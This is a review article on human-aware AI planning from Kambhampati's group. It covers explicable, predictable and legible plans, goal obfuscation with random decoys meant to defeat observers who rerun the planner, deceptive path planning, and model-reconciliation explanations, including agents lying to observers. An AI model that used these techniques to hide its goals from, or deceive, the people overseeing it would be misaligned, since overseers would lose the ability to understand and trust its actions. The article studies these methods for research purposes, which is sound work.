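# Explicable, legible and obfuscatory planning, and when AI agents may lie: the work of Kambhampati's group at Arizona State

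## Planning for an observer: explicable, predictable and legible behaviour

Human-aware planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that take account of the people watching them. An ordinary planning program looks for the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches its goal. A human-aware planner also uses an estimate of what an observer believes about the agent, which lets it act as the observer expects, make its goal clear, hide its goal, or explain itself, truthfully or not.

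Much of the theory comes from a series of papers from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University. The authors vary from paper to paper, and the work is not built around a single system. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, introduced the idea of an explicable plan. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, proposed a common vocabulary because researchers were using the same words in conflicting senses. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) drew the series together in a book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. Springer Nature published the print edition in 2022, and the free online text is dated 2024. Tathagata Chakraborti did not co-write the book, but he is credited in its acknowledgements as the "driving force" behind several of its topics. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility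 with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still uses the vocabulary, listing explicable, predictable and legible planning as related but distinct notions.

### Two models of one agent

The agents in this work solve classical planning problems. Such a problem consists of facts that can be true or false, actions, a cost for each action, a starting state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which add some facts to the state and delete others. For example, a rover on a grid must be in cell 5 to drive from cell 5 to cell 4. Driving there deletes the fact that the rover is in cell 5 and adds the fact that it is in cell 4. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal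 if no other plan costs less.

An observer who is wrong about the problem an agent is solving may misjudge the agent. The agent's model consists of the actions, costs, starting state and goal it plans with. The mental model is what the observer believes these to be. Zhang and colleagues imagine a robot that has to darken a room and can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may well be its lowest-cost plan. That plan makes sense under the robot's model, but it will baffle people in the room who don't know that the robot has trouble moving.

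Even an observer who understands the agent well may be unable to tell what it did, because the observer's sensors are limited. An observation function specifies what those sensors report for each action and resulting state, and several actions may give the same report. For example, someone who learns only that a crate has arrived at a port cannot tell which crate it was. Chakraborti and colleagues noticed that papers on cooperative agents mostly assume the observer sees everything and vary the mental model, while papers on agents that hide their goals vary the sensors and assume the mental model is correct.

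### Three measures

Explicability measures how close a plan is to one that the observer expects, given the mental model. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues score a plan $\pi$ by its distance $D$ from the nearest plan in the set $\Pi_h$ of expected plans:

$$E(\pi) \propto \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_h} -D(\pi, \pi')$$

A plan in the expected set has distance zero and the best possible score. The proportionality sign is used loosely, since the score can be any function that rises as the distance falls. The expected plans are usually taken to be the optimal plans of the mental model.

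Predictability is how well an observer who knows the agent's goal can anticipate what the agent will do next. The score is one divided by the number of ways the agent could still complete its plan according to the observer's mental model, so it is highest when only one completion remains.

Legibility applies when the goal itself is in doubt. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa defined it in 2013 for the motion of robots, as the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal $g^*$ after seeing the behaviour so far: $P(g^* \mid \text{actions so far})$. For a whole movement of duration $T$, *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual weighted average,

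$$\frac{\int_0^T P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

where $\xi_{0 \to t}$ is the path up to time $t$ and the weight $f(t)$ favours early moments. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two objects that stand side by side. A straight line is efficient and is what anyone who knew the target would predict, but for most of its length it could end at either object. A path that swings wide at the start is longer and gives the target away early.

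These terms do not always mean the same thing in different papers. Zhang and colleagues say that legibility in motion planning resembles what they call predictability, and a 2019 paper from the group also uses "plan legibility" for something close to predictability.

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish explicability, predictability and legibility with small grid worlds in which an agent cannot move backwards. In one, the agent takes a detour because its arm might hit the wall on the direct route. The observer doesn't know about the arm, so the detour is inexplicable. But once the agent is under way, only one continuation remains, so the plan is also predictable. Another grid has several shortest routes to a known goal. All are explicable, but only one leaves a single continuation after the first step, so the others are unpredictable. The grid for legibility has three candidate goals, and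 the illegible route keeps all three likely in its early stages.

Before the agent acts, a predictable plan must also be explicable, because the observer has only expectations to rely on. A plan can be predictable without being explicable only after the observer has seen some actions and can extrapolate from them.

Explicability and predictability both assume a known goal, meaning the goal the observer has in mind. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that this may not be the agent's true goal, since the agent can pursue something else and achieve the expected goal along the way. The simulations of Zhang and colleagues allow for such a case. Their rover had a public goal, to fill storage areas and observe certain locations, and hidden goals, which were further cells it had to visit. The researchers labelled a step inexplicable if it brought the rover no nearer to completing the public goal.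 If a hidden cell lies on a shortest route to the public goal, visiting it requires no such step and doesn't affect the score. A high explicability score is therefore evidence that the agent did what the observer expected, but not evidence of why.

### Computing an explicable plan

The plan the observer expects may be impossible for the agent or have far too high a cost. Zhang and colleagues therefore minimise the plan's cost plus $\alpha$ times its distance from the expected plan. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much extra cost the agent will accept to surprise the observer less.

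Sometimes the designer can write the mental model down, for instance on a factory floor where everyone knows how a task should go. For such cases, the book by Sreedharan and colleagues describes reconciliation search, which extends partial plans according to how closely they match what the mental model would produce. The search cannot stop at the first complete plan it finds, because a plan may become a better or worse match as it grows. In the book's example, a car turns left, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator. Other drivers would expect the first two actions, but the late signal makes the plan surprising. The search therefore continues through all plans below a cost ceiling to find less surprising ones.

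The result depends on the choice of distance. A simple one is the share of actions that two plans do not have in common. If one plan is to load, drive and unload, and another is to load, drive and take a photograph, they share two of four distinct actions, so the distance is 0.5. This measure ignores order, so the book adds a distance based on which actions supply the preconditions of others, and another based on the sequence of states. In a 2019 paper, Kulkarni and others learned a combined distance from people's scores of plans.

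More often, nobody can write down the mental model. Zhang and colleagues therefore learn how people interpret plans without reconstructing that model. They assume that a person makes sense of an action by assigning it to some task. Watching the rover, a person might label a drive towards a resource "collect" and an unexpected turn towards an observation point "observe". If the rover then drives straight back, the person has no label to give, and the action counts as inexplicable. A plan's explicability is the fraction of its actions that receive a label. A conditional random field, a statistical model that assigns labels to the items of a sequence, learns from such examples and predicts the labels for new plans. The planner can use these predictions to pick the best of several candidate plans or to guide its search. In simulation, a planner guided by estimates of predictability improved both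 explicability and predictability, while its average plan length grew from about 23 steps to just under 25.

The same paper reports a test with a physical robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked just like the light ones, so the optimal plan could look needlessly long. The researchers trained the system on 23 labelled problems, expanded to about 15,000 examples by renaming the blocks, and then chose eight new problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd. Thirteen people watched videos of an optimal and an explicable plan for each problem, labelled every action and rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10. They could assign a task to 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% in the optimal ones. The explicable plans had an average rating of 9.65, compared with 6.92 for the optimal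 ones, and both differences were significant at p < 0.001. Because the researchers chose problems where the optimal plan was likely to look odd, the results show what explicable planning can gain where it is needed, but are weak evidence of how much it helps on average.

It is less clear that the ratings measure expectation. Three years later Chakraborti and colleagues, four of whom had also written the 2015 paper, called the design "noticeably susceptible" to confusing what people expect a robot to do with what they want it to do. Someone who does not want vacuuming at night and someone who does not expect it may give the same label. They added that a person may be able to assign a task to each action without having expected the whole plan. The tower study is open to both objections, because it asked people for task labels and a comprehensibility rating but never asked them beforehand what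 they thought the robot would do. This may be harmless if the robot only needs to avoid complaints, but it matters more if researchers want to conclude that the system has captured a mental model.

All these methods also assume an agent that plans with explicit actions and costs. Large neural networks trained on robot data now control many robots. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) treats it as an open question whether these networks can produce legible or predictable movement, since most are trained only for task performance.

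### One observer for all three measures

The early definitions do not fit together well, because legibility assumes an observer who considers several possible goals, one of them true, while explicability assumes an observer with a single, possibly mistaken model of the agent. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) derives all three measures from one observer, who holds several possible models of the agent, gives each a prior probability and updates the probabilities as the agent acts. One of the models, $M^0$, covers possibilities the observer has not thought of. It gives every behaviour the same small likelihood, as if the agent acted at random.

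Explicability is then the total probability of all models other than $M^0$, so behaviour is less explicable the more it leads the observer to think "I don't know what this is". Legibility is the total probability of the models, excluding $M^0$, that share the agent's true goal. Predictability is the probability the observer assigns to the continuation the agent is about to carry out. If there is only one model besides $M^0$, and the observer thinks the agent's probability of choosing a plan falls exponentially with the plan's cost, then explicability falls as the plan's extra cost rises, which recovers the older distance-based score.

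With $M^0$ included, an agent that exaggerates its movements to reveal its goal can overdo it. In an invented example, an observer gives "fetching coffee" and "fetching mail" a prior of 0.45 each and $M^0$ the remaining 0.10. The robot takes a very roundabout route, which has a likelihood of 0.001 if it is fetching coffee, 0.00001 if it is fetching mail and 0.01 under $M^0$. Without $M^0$, the observer would be 99% sure of coffee, and the route would count as highly legible under the older theory. With $M^0$, the probability of coffee is only 31%, and the observer mostly suspects a fault or some unknown purpose.

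The authors tested three consequences on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with uneven results:

- A plan should be more surprising if the agent passed over many better ones. Twenty-two people rated the same kind of detour on two maps, and their average surprise on a scale of 0 to 10 was 8.2 where more good alternatives existed and 7.6 where fewer did (p = 0.04). The effect is in the predicted direction, and small.
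- Surprise should not depend on whether one goal or two could account for the behaviour. Groups of 32 and 31 people gave average ratings of 2.2 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference (p = 0.4). Groups of this size could easily miss a modest difference, so the result is weak support for equality.
- Inexplicable behaviour should also be illegible. Of 30 people who saw a roundabout route to the coffee, 27 answered that the robot was after neither coffee nor mail, while 28 of 31 who saw a direct route named coffee correctly.

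The last result is by far the clearest, but its cause is uncertain. The maps also showed a plant and a bin, so a person who answered "neither" may have been confused or may have thought the robot was heading for the bin.

The account also covers the earlier case of a goal the observer has not guessed. If the agent's true model is not among those the observer considers, the agent can still behave optimally for one that is. Its behaviour is then highly explicable, even though the observer gives the true model zero probability. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that their own formula counts this as deceptive, and suggest that it might be seen as a white lie told to ease the interaction. They also describe a stricter agent that picks the least surprising of the plans that are optimal in its own model. They say this agent lies "by omission" at most.

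### Language models as stand-ins for the observer

A planner that reasons about an observer needs information about how people react, and a language model could provide it. The robot would describe its plan to the model and ask how a person would take it. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, using the late-2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They wrote twenty situations, covering explicable, predictable, legible and obfuscatory behaviour (the last keeps several goals open) in each of five domains. They asked the models whether a human observer would perceive the behaviour as the stated kind, and put the same question to a hundred people, twenty for each domain.

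GPT-4 did well on the plain versions, and its answers were closer to the participants' than to the answer key. Averaged over the five domains, the participants agreed with the key 80% of the time on legibility and 83% on predictability, but only 44% on explicability, which is worse than guessing. Either the questions were unclear or people do not apply the group's notion of explicability even just after reading its definition.

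GPT-4 then failed when the researchers altered the text. Irrelevant additions, such as a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible Agent", lowered its accuracy for all four kinds of behaviour. When a sentence stated that the observer could not see the robot, the right answer became "can't say", which GPT-4 gave in only one of twenty cases. Twenty new participants watched a video version of one situation with the robot blurred, and 75% answered correctly. The researchers also faulted GPT-4 for changing its answers over ten repetitions, but they used the highest randomness setting, where some variation is expected.

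These results are now dated, and newer models do better on related tasks. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) used stories about what characters believe to test models that reason before answering. The stories were altered so that the models could not have memorised them. Claude earned 10 of 14 points on the altered stories with its reasoning switched on and 7 with it off. Every model still failed on one kind of alteration, and only GPT-5 earned any credit on another, with half marks. De Haan and colleagues attribute the gains to models finding the right answer more reliably, rather than to a new form of reasoning about minds.

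Closer to planning, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, asked models to infer an agent's goal from some of its actions, which is the task that legibility assigns to the observer. They varied the share of the plan's actions that the model saw:

| Recogniser | True goal among top answers, 10% of actions seen | Same, all actions seen |
|---|---|---|
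| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open weights) | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| Symbolic method | 44.8% | 98.8% |

A robot that used GPT-4o as its observer would gain little by acting legibly, because seeing more actions hardly changed how often GPT-4o identified the goal. GPT-OSS does nearly as well as the symbolic method when it sees every action. It does better than the symbolic method when it sees only a few, partly because the scoring accepted any answer that included the true goal among those tied for first place. In those cases GPT-OSS named almost five goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the symbolic method.

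Gusmão and colleagues scored the models against the agent's actual goal. This is the right test for a goal recogniser, but it isn't enough for a model that stands in for a human observer, which must also make the same mistakes as people. Of these three studies, only that of Verma and colleagues put the same questions to people.

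## Revealing and hiding goals as one planning problem

An agent that can predict what an observer will infer from its actions can hide its goal as well as reveal it. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, treat the two as one problem. Several plans usually achieve the agent's goal, and the agent chooses among them based on what the observer will believe at the end.

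### What the observer can infer

In this framework the agent has $n$ candidate goals, one of which is true. The observer knows which actions the agent can take, its starting state, the candidate goals and the observation function, but not which goal is true. The observer's mental model of the agent is therefore correct in everything except the goal. Each action produces one observation, which the observer receives only after the agent has finished.

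The observer uses the reports to update a belief state. For each report, the observer takes every state that is still possible, considers every action the agent could have taken there, and keeps the resulting states that would have produced that report:

$$b_{i+1} = \{\hat{s}' \mid \hat{s}' = \Gamma(\hat{s}, \hat{a}) \text{ for some } \hat{s} \in b_i \text{ and some action } \hat{a}, \text{ with } O(\hat{a}, \hat{s}') = o_{i+1}\}$$

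Here $\Gamma$ gives the state that an action leads to, $O$ is the observation function, and $o_{i+1}$ is the new report. The true state always stays in the belief state because it produced the reports.

The main example is a port that has to load a sensitive red crate onto a ship and also take in new cargo. The observer's informants notice when a crate is loaded and when cargo arrives, but they cannot tell which crates these are. To keep the numbers small, suppose the port has a single red crate in stock and the new cargo is one crate, either blue or green.

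If the port loads first, the loaded crate must be the red one. After the delivery, the observer doesn't know whether the crate on the dock is blue or green, but the red crate is on the ship in both possible states. If the delivery comes first, the dock holds a red crate and either a blue or a green one before loading. After the loading report, four states are possible: red on the ship with blue left on the dock, blue on the ship with red left on the dock, and the same two with green in place of blue. The observer therefore can't tell which colour is on the ship. Both plans consist of the same two actions, have the same cost and achieve the same result for the port.

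### Four kinds of solution

Kulkarni and colleagues define two solutions for an observer who does not know the goal, and two for an observer who knows the goal but not the actions.

| Solution | What is in doubt | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| k-ambiguous | The goal | At least $k$ candidate goals remain possible |
| j-legible | The goal | At most $j$ candidate goals remain possible |
| l-diverse | The actions | At least $l$ plans fit the reports, and every two are at least $d$ apart |
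| m-similar | The actions | At least $m$ plans fit the reports, and every two are at most $d$ apart |

A goal remains possible if at least one state in the final belief state satisfies it. If the three candidate goals in the port are to ship a red, a blue or a green crate, loading first is 1-legible and loading last is 3-ambiguous. The distance $d$ can be any measure of the difference between two plans, such as the share of actions they don't have in common.

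Hiding and revealing goals differ only in the direction of the inequality on the number of goals. For actions, the inequality on the distance changes direction instead, while the number of plans has a lower limit in both cases. The definition requires $m$ to be at least 2, so, oddly, a plan whose reports fit only one sequence of actions is not m-similar, even though it reveals to the observer exactly what the agent did. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe the aim as leaving at most $m$ similar plans, which suits the purpose better.

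### One search for all four

An ordinary planner saves time by discarding any state it has already reached by another route. Doing that here would be a mistake, because both plans for the port end in the same state but leave the observer with different beliefs, and the planner would keep whichever plan it found first.

The search therefore identifies each node by the agent's true state and $\Delta - 1$ other states from the observer's belief. It starts with $\Delta = 1$, where nodes are compared by true state only, and raises $\Delta$ by one each time it runs out of nodes. Larger values let it keep more routes to the same true state. For each value, a greedy search expands the node that looks closest to a solution.

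Only the goal test and the heuristic, which estimates how far a node is from a solution, depend on the kind of plan. For a k-ambiguous plan, the agent must have reached the goal it is planning for, and $k - 1$ others must be possible in the observer's belief. For a j-legible plan, at most $j - 1$ others may be possible. The heuristics are:

- k-ambiguous: $h_{\text{target}}(s) + h_{k-1}(b)$
- j-legible: $h_{\text{true}}(s) + h_{j-1}(b) - h_{n-j}(b)$
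- l-diverse: $h_{\text{true}}(s) - d_{\min}$
- m-similar: $h_{\text{true}}(s) + d_{\max}$

The first term in each heuristic estimates the cost of reaching the goal from the agent's state $s$. The terms in $b$ estimate how far the observer's belief is from including other goals, and subtracting such a term steers the search away from beliefs that include unwanted goals. The last two heuristics use the smallest and largest distances between plans that fit the reports.

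Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a solution exists is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that the memory needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and that no problem solvable within such memory is harder. The difficulty comes from the number of possible beliefs, each of which is a set of states. Ten true-or-false facts give 1,024 states but $2^{1024}$ sets of states, a number with more than 300 digits.

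The proof starts from a problem already known to be this hard, in which an agent must reach a goal without ever learning what state it is in. That goal and its opposite become the two candidate goals, and the task is to find a plan after which only one of them is possible. This shows that legible planning is equally hard. It doesn't show the same for obfuscation, because the proof sets $k = 1$, and every successful plan is 1-ambiguous.

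### Hiding the goal from someone who has the planner

A k-ambiguous plan may still give the goal away if the observer has a copy of the planning program. The observer can run it with each candidate as the true goal and see which run produces the reports that actually arrived. To prevent this, Kulkarni and colleagues add randomness:

1. The agent draws a random set of $k$ goals that includes the true one.
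2. It draws one goal from this set as a decoy, which may happen to be the true goal, and runs the search as if the decoy were its goal.
3. It keeps the sequence of reports from the resulting plan and discards the plan itself.
4. Among all plans that would produce the same reports, it finds one that reaches the true goal, and carries it out.

Rerunning the program now reveals only the decoy, which is the true goal with probability $1/k$. The paper therefore concludes that even a perfectly rational observer can identify the true goal with probability at most $1/k$.

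This conclusion assumes that the observer initially considered the goals equally probable. If the reports are equally likely under each of the $k$ goals, they leave the relative probabilities of those goals unchanged. Suppose the observer initially gives the true goal a probability of 40% and each of four others 15%. With $k = 3$, the reports rule out two of the others, and the probability of the true goal rises to $0.40 / 0.70$, or 57%, which exceeds the bound of one third. The 2019 paper does not state this assumption. The book adds that the goals must be "independent", which is a different condition.

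Even equal probabilities are not always enough, because when no plan makes all the goals in the chosen set possible, the planner tries another set that includes the true goal. Take three equally likely goals A, B and C with $k = 2$, and suppose reports can be made to fit A and B, or A and C, but never B and C. An agent whose goal is B always ends up using {A, B}, while an agent whose goal is A uses that set only half the time. An observer who knows the procedure and finds that A and B are both possible should therefore give B a probability of two thirds, not one half.

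Repeated observation is a more serious problem. If an agent pursues the same goal several times and picks the other goals in the set at random each time, the true goal appears in every set while the others vary. If there are five candidate goals, $k = 3$, and the final beliefs contain exactly the three chosen goals, the chance that only the true goal has appeared every time is 17% after two runs, 53% after three and 88% after five. The agent could avoid this by keeping the same set while its goal stays the same, but the published procedure does not require it to.

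Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, assume an observer who watches many runs and learns the agent's habits. They accept that the 2019 method is secure against reruns of the program, but note that its observer gets only ambiguous reports, which favours the agent. Their observer sees the agent's exact position at some places and nothing at others. The agent prepares a set of paths to all its possible destinations, and the observer may know the whole set. They minimise the distance the agent still has to travel when the observer becomes certain of its destination, subject to a limit on path cost, or minimise the cost subject to a limit on that distance. They also prove that each map has a minimum for this distance, however high the cost limit. The method guarantees how late the observer becomes certain, but doesn't limit how well the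 observer can guess before then.

### The cost of hiding and revealing

Kulkarni and colleagues tested all four kinds of plan in three standard planning domains. In Blocksworld the agent restacks blocks, and in Logistics and Driverlog it delivers goods by vehicle. They generated 50 random problems for each domain, with five candidate goals per problem. The observer learned the type of each action but not the objects involved, so it could tell that the agent had picked up a block but not which one. The settings were $k = 3$, $j = 2$, $l = 3$ and $m = 3$, with a minimum distance of 0.25 for diverse plans and a maximum of 0.50 for similar ones.

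| Average | k-ambiguous | j-legible | l-diverse | m-similar | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, steps | 12.33 | 12.40 | 10.84 | 11.28 | 9.60 |
| Blocksworld, seconds | 196.9 | 213.7 | 140.9 | 101.0 | 0.99 |
| Logistics, steps | 28.63 | 27.25 | 25.92 | 27.94 | 23.74 |
| Logistics, seconds | 206.1 | 247.9 | 100.0 | 45.1 | 8.31 |
| Driverlog, steps | 14.33 | 13.50 | 13.59 | 12.95 | 11.16 |
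| Driverlog, seconds | 145.0 | 186.1 | 112.0 | 58.5 | 1.54 |

Hiding the goal made plans 21 to 28% longer than optimal ones, which many agents could tolerate. Planning time is a bigger obstacle, at about 200 times that of the optimal planner in Blocksworld. These averages exclude the hardest problems, 8 in Blocksworld, 11 in Logistics and 6 in Driverlog, on which the search for k-ambiguous or j-legible plans exceeded the 20-minute limit. On the problems it solved, the search mostly succeeded with $\Delta = 1$, so the worst case of the complexity proof rarely arose.

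The planner spends part of its time protecting against reruns. To find a plan that reaches the true goal and produces the decoy's reports, it keeps track of every plan that fits those reports. A version that skips this step took 141 seconds in Blocksworld instead of 197, but sometimes returned an incorrect plan.

The legibility test was easy to pass. It used three of the goals and allowed two to remain possible, so a plan passed if it ruled out one. No people took part, so the experiments measure the effort needed to compute and carry out these plans, not whether a human observer would understand or miss the agent's goal.

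### Obfuscation, privacy, security and deception

In their 2018 taxonomy, Chakraborti and colleagues use both "obfuscation" and "privacy" to mean keeping several goals possible. Security is a stronger requirement because it also covers the planning algorithm, which must produce the same observations whichever of those goals it starts from. A private plan is secure only if an observer who reruns the algorithm learns nothing more about the true goal. The random decoy meets a version of this requirement, since the reports depend on the decoy, not on which goal in the set is the true one.

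Deception can go further and make the observer believe something false. The taxonomy seems to have swapped two terms here. It describes simulation as "hiding the truth" and dissimulation as "showing the false", citing Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), which defines them the other way round. In that paper, simulation is showing the false, and occurs when the observer finds some false goal more probable than the real one. Dissimulation is hiding the real, and occurs when some false goal is at least as probable as the real one. Every deceptive step on a path is therefore dissimulation, and some are also simulation. Where the taxonomy concludes that a deceptive plan "may or may not be dissimulating", it should say "simulating".

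Masters and Sardina give the example of a convoy that takes a VIP to one of five destinations while an enemy waits to send an assassin. Successful simulation sends the assassin to the wrong place, while dissimulation leaves the enemy to guess, and the guess may be right. The observer in their model sees every step, so any path eventually reveals its destination. They therefore look for the path that brings the convoy as close as possible to its destination before the real goal becomes and remains the most probable one.

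This approach needs probabilities, which Masters and Sardina derive by assuming that the goals start out equally likely and that the observer expects efficient routes. A k-ambiguous plan needs only a count of possible goals, but the count cannot distinguish concealing a goal from actively misleading the observer. For example, three goals may all remain possible while an observer who expects efficient behaviour is nearly sure of a false one, and the count would be the same if the observer thought all three equally likely. Both papers concern particular kinds of problem. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) extends deception about goals from routes to planning problems in general.

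### Friends and enemies watching at once

An agent may want the same actions to inform one observer and mislead another, like a footballer who feints past an opponent while signalling to a teammate. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) adapt their framework to this case in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*. In their example, a truck must deliver two of four packages. Factories A and B hold two packages each. The friendly observer has a barcode database that shows which factory a package comes from, while the hostile observer cannot tell the packages apart.

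There are six possible pairs of packages, and the hostile observer can never rule out any of them. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friendly observer still has four pairs to consider. If it takes both from factory A, only one pair is left. Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by its goal difference,

$$GD = \frac{|\mathcal{G}_X| - |\mathcal{G}_C|}{n - 1}$$

where $\mathcal{G}_X$ and $\mathcal{G}_C$ are the sets of goals that the hostile and the friendly observer still consider possible. The mixed delivery scores $(6 - 4)/5 = 0.4$, and the delivery from factory A scores the maximum of 1.

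The two observers must differ in their sensors or in what they know at the start. If they begin with the same belief and receive the same reports, they end with the same belief, and the goal difference is zero for every plan. In the experiments, the researchers gave the friendly observer more informative reports in the three larger domains, reasoning that an agent can often supply its allies with better tools. The average goal difference there was still only 0.24 to 0.36, so with five candidate goals, the enemy considered about one to one and a half more goals possible than the friend did.

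The paper repeats the bound of $1/k$ for the hostile observer, this time stating that the goals must be equally probable. However, its search plans directly for the true goal, with no random decoy, so a hostile observer who could rerun the search might do better than $1/k$. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) later takes up the same combination for robot motion, with several observers who have mixed motives and may each see only part of the robot's path. A movement that reveals the goal then helps a friendly observer only if that observer can see it.

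### Observers who act, learn or are mistaken

Kulkarni and colleagues introduce legibility as a way to communicate a goal "as quickly and clearly as possible", but their definition doesn't measure speed. It depends only on the observer's final belief, and the observer receives no reports until the agent has finished. A plan that leaves every candidate goal possible until its last action is therefore as legible as one that reveals the goal with its first. This is a problem for a teammate who has to decide what to do in the meantime, though not for an analyst who studies the records afterwards. The measure that Dragan and colleagues use for robot motion rewards early disclosure. So does the approach Miura and Zilberstein developed in 2020 for problems where actions have uncertain outcomes, which tracks the observer's beliefs during the task. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf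 Planners* reports that Miura and Zilberstein found an agent can keep increasing its legibility by accepting higher plan costs, so a designer nearly always has to balance the two.

The agent must also know the observation function exactly. If one dockworker at the port secretly notes the colours of crates, the plan that was meant to keep three goals open reveals the true one, and the agent has no way to find out. And the observer in the framework only watches. An enemy who could block a road or move to a better vantage point would change which plans are worth hiding, and Kulkarni and colleagues name this as a subject for future work. More recent papers address parts of the problem:

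- *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) models deception as a game in which the opponent also acts, and in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The opponent's attention is limited, and the deceiver exploits this.
- *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) deals with an observer who learns over repeated encounters, the situation in which redrawing the companion goals is dangerous.
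- *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) plans a short stretch at a time for one or several agents, using only what they sense nearby. The agents can change their goals, their false goals and their form of deception as they go, whereas most earlier methods compute one deceptive path through a known environment.

The framework's largest gap is that it doesn't handle observers who have the wrong model. Suppose the observer at the port wrongly believes that the crane cannot lift red crates. If the port loads its only crate, which is red, no state that the observer considers possible fits the report. This leaves the belief state empty, and the framework has no rule for what the observer would think next. A real observer would probably conclude that some part of their model was wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their framework represents what the observer fails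 to see, while the group's work on explicability represents what the observer wrongly expects, and they leave connecting the two to future work. The book's chapter on obfuscation still assumes that the observer has the right model.

The framework is therefore only partly unified. It uses the same definitions and the same search for hiding and revealing both goals and actions, as long as the observer understands the agent correctly, but it does not cover explicability. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) treats legibility, explicability and predictability in one framework for observers who see only part of what the agent does. Its tests use grid mazes, some with corridors hidden from the observer. In some tests, a reward for legibility or predictability alone did not produce behaviour that reliably reached the goal, so the researchers had to add a second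 reward.

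## How a method of explanation can produce lies

When an observer has a mistaken model of an agent, the agent can correct the mistake instead of working around it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) built a method of explanation on this idea in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. The agent searches for corrections that would make its plan make sense in the observer's model, then tells the observer those corrections. One rule keeps the corrections true, and without it the search can return lies.

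### Explanation as correction

Model reconciliation begins with a plan that is optimal in the agent's model but not in the mental model. The observer can therefore point to a foil, an alternative plan that seems better. To find an explanation, the method writes each model as a list of entries, one for every starting fact, goal, precondition, effect and action cost. It then searches through possible corrections:

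1. Start with the mental model.
2. Change one entry so that it agrees with the agent's model, either by adding something the observer has missed or by deleting something the observer wrongly believes.
3. Work out the optimal plan in the changed model. If the agent's plan costs no more, no foil is better, and the changes made so far are the explanation.
4. If it does cost more, try the other changes, and then larger combinations of them.

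The paper's example is Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. An observer who knows none of this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck its arm, drive off and put the block down, and wonders why it tucked its arm. One correction, that the robot cannot move until it has tucked its arm, is enough to explain this.

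This is a minimally complete explanation, the smallest set of changes that makes the plan optimal in the mental model. But if the observer later learns that the torso must be down as well, the plan looks wrong again, because the observer still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set of changes that keeps the plan optimal whatever further true corrections the observer receives. The robot could say that it must lower its torso before moving, and that tucking its arm does this. The observer can then learn the remaining fact without finding fault with the plan.

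Both kinds of explanation can leave a lot out. In four test problems with a simulated rover, the two models differed in ten entries, but the minimally complete explanations contained only one or two changes. Finding these explanations can be slow, because $n$ differences allow $2^n$ combinations and each combination is a new planning problem. In one Blocksworld problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The method assumes that the agent knows the mental model exactly, and that the observer can work out optimal plans as well as the agent can.

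### Explaining the best plan or following a worse one

An agent can avoid explaining itself by following an explicable plan, but that plan may cost more. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the agent choose its plan and its explanation together. The agent must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be optimal in the mental model once the observer has heard the explanation. Among the pairs that qualify, the agent minimises

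$$|\mathcal{E}| + \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - C^*\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of changes in the explanation, $C(\pi)$ is the cost of the plan to the agent, and $C^*$ is the cost of the agent's optimal plan. The larger the weight $\lambda$, the more the agent prefers to explain a cheap plan.

The researchers tested the trade-off on 27 people, who saw a rescue robot's routes on an out-of-date map. The participants had to judge whether each route was optimal, and could give up a few points for an explanation. On average, the robot's optimal plan had a cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 changes to explain. A compromise plan had a cost of 8.5 and took one change, and the explicable plan had a cost of 16 and took none. If these averages described a single problem, the robot would follow the explicable plan for $\lambda$ below about 0.13, the compromise plan between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the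 optimal plan above 0.5.

Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was explicable. The researchers attributed this to scoring that encouraged caution and to the effort of checking a route, since people are not perfect planners.

The group's book adds a penalty for any oddness that remains after the explanation. It also treats explaining as an action the planner can schedule like any other, so some ordinary actions supply part of the explanation. For instance, an observer who sees the robot open a door may infer that the door was unlocked.

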